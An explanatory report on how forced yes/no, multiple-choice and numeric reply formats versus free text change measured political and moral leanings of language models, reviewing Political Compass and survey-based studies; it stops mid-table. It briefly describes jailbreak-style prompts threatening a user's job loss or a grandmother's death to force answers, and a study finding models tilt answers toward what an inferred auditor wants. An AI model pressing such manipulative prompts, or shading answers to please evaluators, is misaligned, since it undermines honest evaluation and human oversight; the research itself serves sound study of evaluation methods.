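# Restricted and free answers in language model evaluation: when forced yes/no, multiple-choice or numeric replies change the result

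## What it means to restrict a model's answer

A large language model is a program that generates text in reply to text. Researchers test these models for political, moral and social leanings by asking them questions, much as pollsters do with people. Most of these tests accept only a restricted answer, which is a short reply from a fixed set, such as yes or no, one of several options, or a number on a scale. A free-text answer is in the model's own words. The same model can show different leanings under these two answer formats, so anyone who runs or judges such a test needs to know how much of the result is due to the format.

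### One proposition, four requests

A forced-choice prompt requires a model to pick one of the listed options, with no room for a neutral answer or a refusal. For example, a researcher can give a model the proposition "The rich are too highly taxed" with four options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and tell it to reply with only the label of one option. The researcher can also list the options without that instruction, or drop them and ask for a short opinion piece. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tried all three versions on this proposition and 61 others, and found that the models' answers changed from one version to the next.

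A fourth version comes from ordinary use. People usually ask a chatbot for help with a task, such as writing a letter to the local paper about a tax rise or notes for a class debate on taxing wealth, and few give it a survey item. *IssueBench* (2025) contains 2,490,576 requests for this kind of help, made by combining 212 political issues, each framed in three ways, with 3,916 templates for writing tasks. The issues and templates come from records of real conversations between users and models. Such a request need not ask for an opinion, so any leaning the model has on the issue has to show in the letter or the notes.

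Even the opinion piece is partly restricted. Röttger and colleagues added an instruction to take a clear stance, for or against, so that they could compare the pieces with the multiple-choice answers. A piece that only weighed both sides would have broken the instruction.

### How a model produces an answer

Models process text in tokens. A token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark, and in English it averages about four characters, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software picks one token based on those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) use these probabilities to classify the sentiment of the sentence "I like Jackie Chan". They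 write a prompt that stops just before the verdict and check whether "positive" or "negative" is the more probable next token. For an opinion question, a researcher can label the options A to D and end the prompt where the letter belongs, so that each letter has a probability before the model has written anything. The researcher can record those probabilities, or let the model write and then read the text, but the two methods do not always give the same answer. Reasoning models generate hidden tokens before the visible reply, so even a one-letter answer is not the first thing they produce.

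### Three decisions under one label

Papers tend to describe their method in a single phrase, "multiple-choice" or "open-ended". The phrase covers three separate decisions.

One kind of restriction concerns the options a question offers, such as how many there are and whether they include a middle option or "don't know". *QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025) presents a software package for putting questionnaires to models. The package can add or remove a middle option, or delete "don't know", without changing the question itself. It also lets the researcher choose whether the model gets each question in a fresh conversation, all of them in turn in one conversation, or the whole list at once.

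Evaluators also decide what the model may reply, and they can restrict it with a prompt or with software. A forced-choice prompt works only when the model follows it. Restricted decoding is software that lets the model generate only tokens belonging to a valid answer. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, had models fill in a template with one blank, and the software blocked everything except the valid options. This makes refusal impossible, so the lack of refusals in the data is not evidence that the model would have answered without the restriction.

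The last decision is the readout, the procedure that turns the model's output into a recorded answer. A readout may use the probabilities of the option letters, search the text for a label, or have someone classify the whole reply. Changing the readout can change the result even when the other two decisions stay the same. In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) asked eight models in six languages about short moral stories. They read many of the replies twice, once by the opening "yes" or "no" and once by the full sentence. The two readings nearly always matched after a plain question ("Was what Finn did wrong?") but often differed after a negative one ("Wasn't what Finn did wrong?"). Huang and colleagues use "readout" more broadly than this report does, to cover the question form, the constraint and the reading together.

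A non-answer is a reply that picks no allowed option, whether it refuses, stays neutral or argues both sides. The decisions for the proposition on taxing the rich are as follows.

| Request | Options in the question | Replies permitted | What the researcher records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options with an order to choose | Four | One label | The label, or a non-answer if the model disobeys |
| Options without the order | Four | Any text | The option that the text picks, or a non-answer |
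| Opinion piece with a clear stance | None | Any text that takes a side | Agreement, disagreement or neither |
| Ordinary request for help | None | Any text | The side that the text favours, if any |

The first two requests contain the same question and the same options. Many papers would call both of them "multiple-choice".

### The questionnaires

The tax proposition comes from the Political Compass Test (PCT), a questionnaire on a public website. It consists of 62 one-sentence propositions about the economy, personal values, society, the nation, religion and sex. Each has four options, "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" and "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Weighted sums of the answers give two scores between −10 and +10, an economic score from left to right and a social score from libertarian to authoritarian.

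The website does not publish the weights. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) estimated them by submitting 372 random sets of answers and working back from the scores. By their reconstruction, 18 propositions count only towards the economic score, 43 count only towards the social score, and one, about restraining monopolies, counts towards neither. Switching from one extreme option to the other moves the economic score by an average of 1.11 points for an economic proposition, and the social score by 0.47 for a social one. A model whose answers vary on three or four economic propositions can therefore shift by several points on the economic axis.

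The PCT is a weak instrument. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) points out that it lacks the psychometric testing behind academic questionnaires, and recommends reading its scores only as relative measures. Debevc and colleagues add that random answers average zero on both axes, so a model that ignores the propositions can get the same score as a moderate. A model that agrees with everything does not score at the centre, because agreement itself shifts the score politically. Röttger and colleagues knew most of these criticisms but chose the PCT because a dozen papers had already used it on language models by February 2024, and because its format matches that of most other tests of values and opinions.

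The PCT has no neutral option, and so no score for "it depends", which matters more here than the weights do. A researcher who wants to place a model on the compass needs it to take a side on each proposition, and a forced-choice prompt is the obvious way to make it do so.

Other studies take their questions from opinion polls. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built the dataset OpinionQA from 1,498 questions in the American Trends Panel, run by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. They compared models' answers with those of 60 demographic groups. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) combined 2,203 questions from Pew's international polls with 353 from the World Values Survey to make GlobalOpinionQA. The latest wave of the World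 Values Survey covers beliefs and values in 66 countries and regions, with more than 1,000 respondents in each and over 50 translations, according to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025).

These polls often offer more options than the PCT, which changes what counts as a non-answer. One World Values Survey item, on whether employers should favour citizens over immigrants when jobs are scarce, includes the options "neither agree nor disagree" and "don't know". A model that replies "neither agree nor disagree" to this item has given a valid answer, but the same reply to the PCT's proposition on taxing the rich is a non-answer. Comparing non-answer rates between two questionnaires therefore requires checking both lists of options.

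Pollsters have long dealt with non-answers from people, which they call item nonresponse. The Pew Research Center notes that questions with fixed options get fewer non-answers than open-ended ones. But a person can always decline to answer, while restricted decoding forces a model to give one of the allowed answers.

### Why researchers restrict answers

Researchers restrict a model's answers mostly because it saves work and computing. A few lines of code can count option labels, whereas somebody has to read free text. Röttger and colleagues instead used a judge model, a language model that classifies another model's free-text answers. To check its classifications, two of them labelled 200 replies by hand and settled disagreements with a third. Huang and colleagues had 1.1 million replies, so people could check only a small sample. Free text also takes more computing to produce. Ahnert and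 colleagues report that letting a model write at length before classifying its answer is orders of magnitude less computationally efficient.

A restricted answer needs no judge, so a judge's mistakes cannot enter the result. Durmus and colleagues make this point when they write that multiple-choice responses "can be scored objectively compared to open-ended questions". But only the step from the label to the score is objective. Careful scoring cannot show whether the label represents what the model would have written without the options.

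A better reason is that surveys come with thousands of human answers already sorted into the same options. One question in GlobalOpinionQA is whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model that Durmus and colleagues tested gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%. Among human respondents, 41.2% chose it in the United States and 83.08% in Russia. These figures can be compared only because the model and the people had the same options. An essay by the model on democracy and prosperity would not provide a percentage to compare with the human results. Santurkar and colleagues add that experts have chosen the survey topics and worded the questions to be unambiguous.

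Sometimes researchers need a restricted answer because that is what they are studying. Ahnert and colleagues wanted to predict which boxes particular people would tick in a survey. They compared eight ways of getting such an answer from a model, on four political surveys, and the methods that restricted the reply came closest to the human answers overall. This is a good reason to restrict replies when simulating surveys, but it does not apply to studies of what a chatbot tells its users.

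Restricted formats also persist out of habit, because once a few well-known papers have used one, later papers need it to compare results. *Framing the Narrative* (2026), for example, keeps a five-point agreement scale partly to replicate earlier work on political bias. It also uses open text for some of its tests, on the ground that this is closer to how people use an assistant.

Researchers who restrict answers usually acknowledge the limitations. Durmus and colleagues warn that these surveys were not designed for language models, which limits their validity when applied to them. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) says it is unclear whether telling a model to answer "yes" or "no" reveals anything about how it behaves in other uses.

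### When the format changes the conclusion

Replies always differ between formats, at least in wording, because a model limited to a letter from A to D can't write an essay. That difference alone is no objection to a study. The question is when the format also changes the study's conclusion.

*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reviews research on forced choice and finds that forcing a choice systematically changes models' outputs, but that researchers disagree about the direction of the change. One study in the review corrected for the order and labels of the options and found that the models' choices moved closer to chance. Another found multiple-choice and open-ended answers fairly consistent.

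Whether a restricted format changes the conclusion depends partly on which conclusion is meant. Suppose that a forced-choice prompt moves two models two points to the left on the economic axis of the Political Compass Test (PCT). If the first model was to the left of the second, it still is. But if the second model started at +1, it now scores −1, so whether it appears to lean left depends on the format. The questionnaire can't show in either format whether a model will slant the letters it drafts for users.

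A single experiment can produce one conclusion that holds across formats and another that does not. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) measures how far models give way when a user states an opinion and when a user disputes their answer. It ranks the models under restricted and open formats and compares the rankings. For stated opinions, the rankings matched well, with average correlations between 0.78 and 0.93, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For disputes, the correlations were between 0.30 and 0.63. A researcher with only the restricted answers could not have told which of the two rankings depended on the format.

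## Choosing an answer format that fits the claim

The right answer format depends on what the researcher wants to claim. Studies of political and moral leanings usually have one of four targets: what users will read, a stable tendency of the model, a prediction of how people would answer a survey, or the behaviour of a model used to return only a verdict.

### What users will read

A researcher who claims that a chatbot slants the text it writes for people should test it with the kinds of requests people make and let it answer at length. Röttger and colleagues recommend this, and they advise keeping the claim as narrow as the test. Slant in blog posts about taxes, for example, may not be evidence of slant in news summaries.

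Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, also objects to political questionnaires because users rarely give a chatbot a fixed list of answers. Rozado therefore measured free text in three ways. The first compared the models' vocabulary with that of Republicans and Democrats in the US Congress. In the other two, a judge model labelled the leaning of policy recommendations and rated the sentiment of passages about 290 public figures. The fourth method was a set of three restricted questionnaires. All four methods showed that chatbots leaned left, so the free text confirmed the direction the questionnaires gave. Base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, scored near the centre on the questionnaires but leaned slightly left in free text, possibly because they often answer questionnaires incoherently.

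Users also see refusals, so a study of what users see should treat non-answers as results. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) reports separately how often an assistant takes a position and which position it takes. On Catalan independence, the Chinese model DeepSeek answered 56% of the questions from users who presented themselves as strongly unionist, and 5% of those from users who presented themselves as strongly pro-independence. A prompt that succeeded in forcing an answer to every question would have removed this difference. Anthropic's model Claude declined at least 97% of the time regardless of who was asking, which left ten answers, too few to show how its stance varied with the user.

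### A stable tendency of the model

The claim that a model leans left covers situations the researcher has not tested. To support it, the researcher has to find the same leaning under several answer formats, because if it appears under only one, that format might have produced it.

In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) compared two answer formats on moral dilemmas with two possible courses of action. Ten models rated each course on numeric scales, under 24 combinations of scale and wording. Separately, they stated a decision in their own words, and a judge model classified it. The two measures had a median correlation of 0.87. Since the formats share little except that neither offers a yes or a no, this agreement is good evidence that the models' positions on these dilemmas do not come from the format.

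Restricted answers can help support a claim about a model's choices, especially when those choices have consequences. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models choose between tasks and then perform the one they chose. The models showed stable dispositions, such as avoiding tedious work. This supports a claim about which tasks models pick, but not about how well they do a tedious task when they have no alternative.

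### How people would answer a survey

As Ahnert and colleagues' results suggested, restricted answers are the natural choice for predicting survey results, because the survey restricted people's answers too. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) showed OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans the same pairs of life stories and asked which life in each pair they would prefer.

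The researcher should copy the survey's options exactly, including any "don't know". Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, who ran experiments on survey wording in the 1970s, asked Americans whether the courts dealt too harshly with criminals. According to Effortmark's *Book review* (2011) of their work, 6.8% of people replied "don't know" when the question did not mention that answer, while 29.0% chose "not enough information" when the question offered it. A model that matched the share of such answers in one version would be wrong by about 22 percentage points on the other.

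A model can predict conservative voters' answers accurately and still write left-leaning letters, so success at this task is not evidence of the model's own leaning.

### A model that returns a bare verdict

Some deployed models give only restricted answers. A moderation filter returns "allow" or "block", and a grader returns "pass" or "fail". An AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) may need another model's approval before its next step. Software acts on the label in these systems, so testing them with free-text answers would be artificial.

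A test of a deployed system should use the deployed prompt, with the same labels in the same order, the same reasoning setting and the same readout, so that the results include any errors the format causes. For example, if a moderation filter always lists "allow" first and the model favours the first option, the filter will let through posts that it should block. Averaging results over every order of the options would hide this error and make the filter look better than it is. Huang found that all 23 model configurations in the study had some pull towards a particular word, position or verdict. A researcher who instead wants the model's moral view should cancel such pulls. Counterbalancing, or asking each question under every order or labelling of the options, cancels a pull towards a position or a label. It doesn't cancel a pull towards the affirmative verdict, so the researcher also has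 to ask each question in opposite forms, such as "do you approve?" and "do you oppose?", and combine the answers.

### The argument that forcing reveals a hidden leaning

Many researchers use forced-choice prompts even when they want to know what users will read or what a model's stable leaning is. The usual defence is that chatbots have learned to sound neutral, so researchers have to force a choice to find out which way they lean.

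1. The model has a leaning on the issue, whatever the form of the question.
2. Training has taught the model to keep this leaning out of its ordinary replies.
3. A forced-choice prompt overcomes that training and adds no push of its own.
4. Therefore the option that the model picks shows its leaning.

Röttger and colleagues attribute this view to *AI in the Gray* (Ghafouri, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) and quote its phrase about giving a model "the freedom to manifest its inherent biases". But *AI in the Gray* uses the phrase to describe questions with no answer options. Ghafouri and colleagues put about 2,800 topics from the debating website Kialo to models as plain questions. They thought forced tests were "becoming inapplicable" because newer models increasingly replied to the Political Compass Test with a disclaimer.

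A model may show a political leaning even when it isn't forced to choose an answer. In one study, a version of ChatGPT was asked whether free trade was preferable to tariffs. It disclaimed any opinion, then gave only arguments for free trade. On 116 topics whose wording favoured authority, it produced 144 libertarian arguments, 41 authoritarian ones and 335 that fitted neither label. ChatGPT also labelled the arguments, but the researchers checked a sample by hand and found the labels reasonably accurate.

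Röttger and colleagues reply that if a model takes a side only when forced to, the side it picks does not justify conclusions about the model. This is right about the model's default. If a model normally declines to take a side on taxing the rich, a forced "disagree" does not change that. But a defender of forcing can accept this, since step 2 is the claim that the default hides the leaning. The disagreement is then about whether the first three steps are true.

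*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) offers some support for step 2. Tam compared a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, before and after the training that turns a base model into a chatbot. A probe built from tweets by members of Congress identified a direction in the chatbot's internal activity that separates Republican from Democratic text. The chatbot's ordinary replies to 84 open-ended prompts were neutral, but pushing its activity along this direction could make its text more partisan. So the training had not removed the model's capacity for partisan text.

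However, a model's ability to express a view does not show that it leans toward that view, and Tam's examples count against step 1. The base model continued "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege", and wrote that Medicare for All would "be a disaster for the American people". If this model's neutral replies hide anything, it is a mixture of partisan views that varies with the prompt. Tam suggests that the leftward lean in forced tests may itself result from the format, but this remains a conjecture because the 84 prompts did not force a choice.

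Step 3 is the weakest. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) had models describe who was probably asking them a typical test question. In 94% of 353 replies, they named a researcher, pollster or academic, often citing the multiple-choice format as the clue. Asked which answer this person wanted, they chose the Democratic one 75% of the time and the Republican one 11%. These descriptions may not explain how the models answer the test question itself. But if models do adapt to the person they think is asking, the multiple-choice format pushes their answers to the left, separately from any effect of the proposition.

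A forced choice also turns indifference into a preference. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare pairs of values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and let them reply "equal preference" or "depends". Every model gave one of these two replies in at least 48% of the comparisons, and some did in all of them. If the models had been able to choose only between the two values, each of these replies would have been recorded as a preference for one of them.

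### Whether forced answers predict anything else

A forced answer may predict what a model will do even if it reveals no hidden leaning, but the empirical results so far are mixed.

Mahajan and colleagues ranked 16 values for each model, first by its stated comparisons and then by its choices in 3,000 written dilemmas. When both parts forced a choice, the two rankings for one large model, Llama 3.1 405B, had a correlation of about 0.2. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when the model could reply "equal preference" or "depends" to the stated comparisons and those replies were left out of the ranking. The forced stated answers had mixed real priorities with noise. When the dilemmas allowed neutral replies too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because few decisive choices remained to rank. Stated preferences therefore best predicted actions when models could decline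 to state a preference but had to choose how to act, although these actions were only options in written scenarios.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, had seven models choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another, and fitted a ranking to the choices. The rankings were very coherent and predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fitting. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition whose sponsor would fund a given outcome if the entry won. Judge models preferred the entry written for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which was indistinguishable from chance. The higher-ranked outcome did not reliably improve the writing in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. Simply telling the models to try hard improved it in 25 of the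 28, so the judges could detect better work.

This is a severe test, since people who prefer one charity to another do not necessarily write better for it. Other behaviour is closer to the original question. According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary, *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that models' preferences matched their advice on donations and their patterns of refusal, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. Even behaviour close to the original question can be hard to predict. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers to direct questions to predict their choices in the last round of economic games. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model itself would end up with.

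A researcher who wants to treat a forced answer as evidence of some other behaviour should therefore measure that behaviour too, at least on a sample. Consistent answers are not a substitute for this. The models Zhou and Ackerman tested were highly consistent in their choices, but those choices did not carry over to their writing.

### Open and closed questions put to people

Survey researchers ran into the same problem decades ago. They call a question closed if it comes with a list of answers, and open if people answer in their own words. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) describes an experiment in which Schuman and Presser asked comparable groups of people what they most wanted in a job. Given a list of five answers, 59.1% chose important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment, and 17.2% chose chances for advancement. Without the list, 21.3%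 and 1.8% gave answers of those kinds. Nearly 60% of the open answers, such as pleasant work or good conditions, were not on the list.

A poor list of choices could have explained the difference between the open and closed questions, so Schuman and Presser wrote a new list based on the open answers. It still covered only 58% of the answers to the open question, and the two forms still produced different results. The form also affected comparisons between groups. In the first experiment, men chose pay and advancement more often than women did on the closed question, but not on the open one.

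Pew ran a similar comparison after the 2008 US presidential election, asking voters which issue had mattered most to their vote. Pew Research Center's *Increase in Early Voting* reports that 58% chose the economy from a list of five issues, while 35% named it without a list. For energy policy, 6% chose it from the list and less than half a percent named it without one. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* reports that 8% of those who heard the list gave an answer outside it, compared with 43% of those asked the open question. The economy came first in both formats, but Obama voters named it more often than McCain voters by 22 points with the list (68% against 46%) and by 32 points without it (50% against 18%).

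These figures matter when comparing models with people. A model that reproduced the open answers perfectly would seem to underrate the economy by 23 points if a researcher compared it with the closed poll.

The experiments do not show that open questions are better. Kalton and Schuman report indirect evidence that closed answers sometimes classify people more accurately. Schuman and Presser found no "strong support for the superiority of open questions", as Effortmark quotes them. They also warned that the wording of an open question can unintentionally limit the answers too.

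People also produce opinions on demand. When Schuman and Presser asked about proposed laws that hardly anyone would have heard of, 30% gave a view, but 10% or fewer did when there was an explicit "no opinion" option. Most of those who answered had guessed what the law was about and responded sensibly to their guess, so their opinions were new but not random. A model's forced answer could likewise be put together on the spot from more general tendencies, which would explain how it can predict some behaviour without revealing a settled view.

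The comparison with people has limits. A list can remind people of answers they would not have thought of, which accounts for part of the gap between open and closed questions. Forgetting can't explain why a chatbot stays neutral when the prompt lists all four PCT options. Its neutrality more likely comes from training.

Most of the PCT's difficulty also comes from its lack of a neutral option, and research on middle options in human surveys is a closer precedent for that problem. In Presser and Schuman's experiments, offering a middle option raised the share of neutral answers by 10 to 20 percentage points. The extra neutral answers came from the two sides in proportion to their size, so the balance of opinion stayed the same. But the balance changed in two of three similar experiments by Kalton and colleagues. Researchers who force models to choose therefore can't assume that removing the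 neutral option leaves the balance of answers unchanged.

Two forms of a question are easier to compare in models than in people. Pollsters give each form to a different group because people remember what they have just answered. A researcher can put both forms to the same model in fresh conversations and see exactly which propositions it accepts in one form and rejects in the other.

### From claim to format

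The table gives a format for each of the four targets, and adds a narrower claim for studies that keep the forced-choice prompt.

| Claim | Answer format | Non-answers |
|---|---|---|
| Users will read slanted text | Free text, in reply to requests like theirs | Report them as a result |
| The model has a stable leaning | Several formats, with a check against other behaviour | Allow them and report how often they occur |
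| People would give these answers to a survey | The survey's own wording and options | Allow them only where the survey did |
| A deployed filter, grader or approval step returns these verdicts | The deployed prompt, labels and readout | Treat them as the deployed software does |
| The model takes this side when it has to take one | Forced-choice prompt | Report how often the model still declined |

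## What models say when they are not forced to choose

Röttger and colleagues reviewed 12 papers that had given language models the Political Compass Test (PCT) and found that ten used a forced-choice prompt. The other two let the model write freely and classified its text as agreement or disagreement. All 12 tested some version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and seven tested no other model. The papers that forced a choice did so in different ways and often did not report the exact prompt.

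PCT results for language models therefore came largely from one family of models that had been instructed to choose an option. Röttger and colleagues tested how this instruction affected the answers. They first removed it, then added it back in four versions of varying strength, and finally removed both the instruction and the options. The experiments date from January 2024 and the models are now old, so the percentages below are no guide to current systems, though the method still applies.

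### Ten models without the order to choose

The ten models were three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, two versions of Mistral 7B, a Mistral-based model called Zephyr, and two versions each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each model received all 62 propositions with the four options and a question asking for its opinion, but no instruction to pick one. A reply was valid if it gave exactly one of the four options as its answer, so neutral replies did not count.

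Zephyr, both versions of GPT-4 and one version of GPT-3.5 gave no valid answers, and the other version of GPT-3.5 gave one. The smallest Llama 2 model gave valid answers to 6.5% of the propositions and the middle-sized one to 45.2%. The two Mistral versions gave valid answers most often, to 75.8% and 71.0% of the propositions, which left 15 and 18 without a valid answer.

This experiment measured whether a model picked an option, not which one. It can't show whether forcing moved GPT-4 left or right, because GPT-4 gave no unforced answers to compare with the forced ones. But it shows that a PCT score for any of the GPT models consists almost entirely of answers the model would not have given without being ordered to choose. This is a serious problem for the 12 earlier papers, since GPT-3.5 was the one model they all tested.

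### Stronger orders

Röttger and colleagues then added forced-choice prompts of increasing strength. In the mildest, they told the model to answer only with the label of an option. In the second, they added that it had to pick one of the four options. In the third, they said that the user would otherwise lose their job, and in the fourth, that the user's grandmother would also die. Such threats come from jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its own rules.

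The models responded very differently to the four instructions. One version of Mistral gave a valid answer every time with all four. The GPT-3.5 models gave valid answers at least 80.6% of the time. Both GPT-4 models almost never complied with any of the instructions. The Llama 2 models complied with the two plain instructions but stopped answering when the prompt mentioned a lost job or a dead grandmother. Zephyr and the other Mistral version did best with the mildest instruction.

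No single forced-choice prompt would have worked for all ten models. The job-loss prompt would have given a researcher a complete questionnaire from one Mistral model, a nearly complete one from the newer GPT-3.5, and very little from Llama 2 or GPT-4. Using the most effective prompt for each model would make the data more complete, but the models would then differ in their prompts as well as in their answers.

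Even with the order held constant, small changes to the wording of the question changed the scores. Röttger and colleagues wrote ten versions of the opening question, such as "What is your view" in place of "What is your opinion", and used them on the two models that complied best. Mistral scored −3.6 on the economic axis and −5.2 on the social axis when asked for its "perspective", but −6.0 and −3.5 when asked how it "perceives" the propositions. GPT-3.5 moved from −1.5 and −1.9 to −3.2 and −4.4 between two of the wordings. Both shifts were larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the PCT website's chart for 2020. Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter under every wording, so the results were consistent enough to place them in that quarter but not to say how far left they stood.

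### What the non-answers contained

An invalid reply can be anything from a flat refusal to a long essay. Two of the researchers read 100 invalid replies, ten from each model, from the experiment in which the prompt did not order the model to choose an answer. They noted whether the model disclaimed any opinion and, separately, how it responded to the proposition.

In 95 of the 100 replies the model stressed that it could not express an opinion, usually by saying that an AI has none. It still argued for both sides of the proposition in 63 of the 100 replies, and for only one side in 22. It refused to answer in six, and the remaining nine fitted none of these descriptions. Calling the share of invalid answers in this experiment a "refusal rate" would be misleading, since nearly all of them discussed the proposition.

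The 22 one-sided replies matter most for a study of political leaning. Like ChatGPT's reply on free trade, they clearly favor one position, but a script that searches for option labels would not record it.

The figure for refusals is the least certain of the four. The two readers disagreed on 18 replies, and in ten of those only one reader had called the reply a refusal. The sample also gives each model equal weight, although some models produced 62 invalid replies and one produced 15. The percentages are therefore averages across models, not shares of all invalid replies.

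### From four options to free text

In the last experiment, Röttger and colleagues removed the answer options. They wrote ten prompts that asked the model to express its opinion on a proposition in a format such as a blog post, opinion piece or podcast. They compared the results with the same two models' (GPT-3.5 and Mistral) answers to the ten multiple-choice prompts.

On 19 of the 62 propositions, GPT-3.5 agreed under most of the multiple-choice prompts and disagreed under most of the writing prompts. Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model changed from disagreement to agreement on any proposition.

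Röttger and colleagues also looked at the political direction of these changes. On economic propositions, 4 of GPT-3.5's 6 changes (66.6%) and 7 of Mistral's 10 (70.0%) went from left to right. On social propositions, 11 of GPT-3.5's 13 changes (84.6%) and 9 of Mistral's 13 (69.2%) went from authoritarian to libertarian. These counts are small, and 4 out of 6 is very weak evidence of a shift to the right.

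A general move towards disagreement would also explain the results, more simply than a change of ideology. Every change went from agreement to disagreement, so its political direction depended on how the PCT worded the proposition. A model that stops agreeing with a left-wing proposition moves to the right, but if the test had worded the same issue the other way round, the same tendency to disagree would have looked like a shift to the left. Either the multiple-choice format produced too much agreement, or the writing prompts produced too much disagreement, and this experiment can't show which. In the 200 free-text replies that the researchers labelled by hand, the models disagreed with the proposition 79% of the time.

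Free-text answers also changed with the prompt. Mistral switched between agreeing and disagreeing on 10 of the 62 propositions, and GPT-3.5 did so on 13. With multiple choice, the counts were 14 and 23. Röttger and colleagues warn that free text may look steadier only because the models tended to disagree with every proposition when answering that way.

The comparison leaves out models that resist forcing, because the researchers chose GPT-3.5 and Mistral for giving the most valid answers when forced to choose. More importantly, the writing prompts still demanded a clear stance, so the experiment removed the answer options but not the pressure to choose. Even so, GPT-3.5 took no side in 8.7% of its free-text replies, compared with 1.9% of its multiple-choice replies. It would probably have written many more balanced pieces if the prompts hadn't demanded a stance, given how it responded to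 the options without that instruction.

### How often newer models decline

In the evidence from 2026, how often current models decline political questions depends on the model, the topic and the request. Changing any one of these can move the rate from almost zero to almost 100%.

The widest gap between models appears in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, which tested six systems that were current in July 2026. It asked each model "So should abortion be legal?" without listing options or telling it to choose, then requested a direct answer twice. When the user had revealed nothing about their politics, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 declined to take a position 2% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Mistral Small 3.2 and Google's Gemma 4 declined between 98% and 100% of the time. Replies that set out both sides without endorsing either counted as declining.

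The topic mattered just as much. Five of the six systems always took a position on whether humans are the main cause of climate change and whether it is a serious threat, while Gemma declined 16% of the time. Almost no reply avoided saying whether Nazism was evil. If a questionnaire mixes settled and contested issues, most of the non-answers will therefore be on the contested ones, which are usually the reason for the study.

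In 2024, GPT-4 gave no valid answers to the Political Compass Test unless forced to choose, while in 2026 GPT-5.5 almost always answered when asked about abortion. The questions differ, so this comparison doesn't cleanly measure change over time. But it is enough reason not to assume that a new model will decline to answer as often as an older one from the same company.

Most current models also choose an option when told to. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 72 models a Swiss questionnaire of 75 policy questions and told them to reply with one of four options and nothing else. Only four models declined more than a quarter of the questions. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro declined the most, at 83.6%.

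Barmettler also asked nine leading models to vote on 48 real Swiss referendums, with varying amounts of official information. Gemini declined 98% of the votes in German when the prompt contained only a short summary, but 13% when it contained the full official text with arguments for and against. Grok declined more often with the two longer versions (between 22% and 27% of the German votes) than with the summary (less than 9%). So adding background information to make a question fairer may also change which models answer it.

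Models seldom refuse to help with a text. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) reports that five commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3, refused between 1% and 10% of requests for help with one side of a political issue. They added opposing views or caveats in 27% to 42% of their replies. Counting only refusals would therefore miss most of the models' resistance to taking a side in this setting.

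*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) found something similar for 107 issues in the Swedish election of 2026. When the request framed the issue neutrally, none of the six models refused most requests on any issue. GPT's replies were mostly neutral or ambivalent on 77 of the 107 issues. On 50 issues, Grok's most common reply only supported the proposition.

GPT was the most willing of six systems to take a position on abortion in one study, and the most neutral of six when helping with Swedish political texts in another. The studies differ in language, country and issues, so they do not contradict each other, but they show why asking a model directly is a poor way to predict how one-sided its drafts will be.

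However, *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on 24 political issues and found that they took a side in almost all cases. Earlier research had not covered most of these issues, so the models may have had less training in staying neutral on them. Still, the result contradicts the general claim that current models stay neutral unless forced to choose.

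### Sorting the replies

Researchers who let models decline have to decide what counts as declining, which is hardest when a reply favors neither side. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* classifies such replies by whether the model presents the view as its own. A model that writes that it finds the arguments evenly balanced has taken a position, while one that writes that it can't take sides and then reports what each side believes has declined. When a model states one side as fact without calling it an opinion, the study puts the reply in a separate category but still scores its direction.

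Some replies are unusable for reasons unrelated to politics, such as being in the wrong format. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, asked eight models about matters such as their own shutdown, using five question formats. One of them, Hermes 3, gave a usable answer only 37.1% of the time. Only 1.3% of its replies were refusals, while 54.3% were in the wrong form, and about a third of all its replies hit the length limit. Claude Opus 4.8 gave usable answers 63.3% of the time, and 18.4% of its replies were refusals. Grouping all unusable replies as "missing" would have made Hermes look more reluctant than Claude.

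The table combines these distinctions into a scheme for a questionnaire like the PCT.

| Reply | How to record it |
|---|---|
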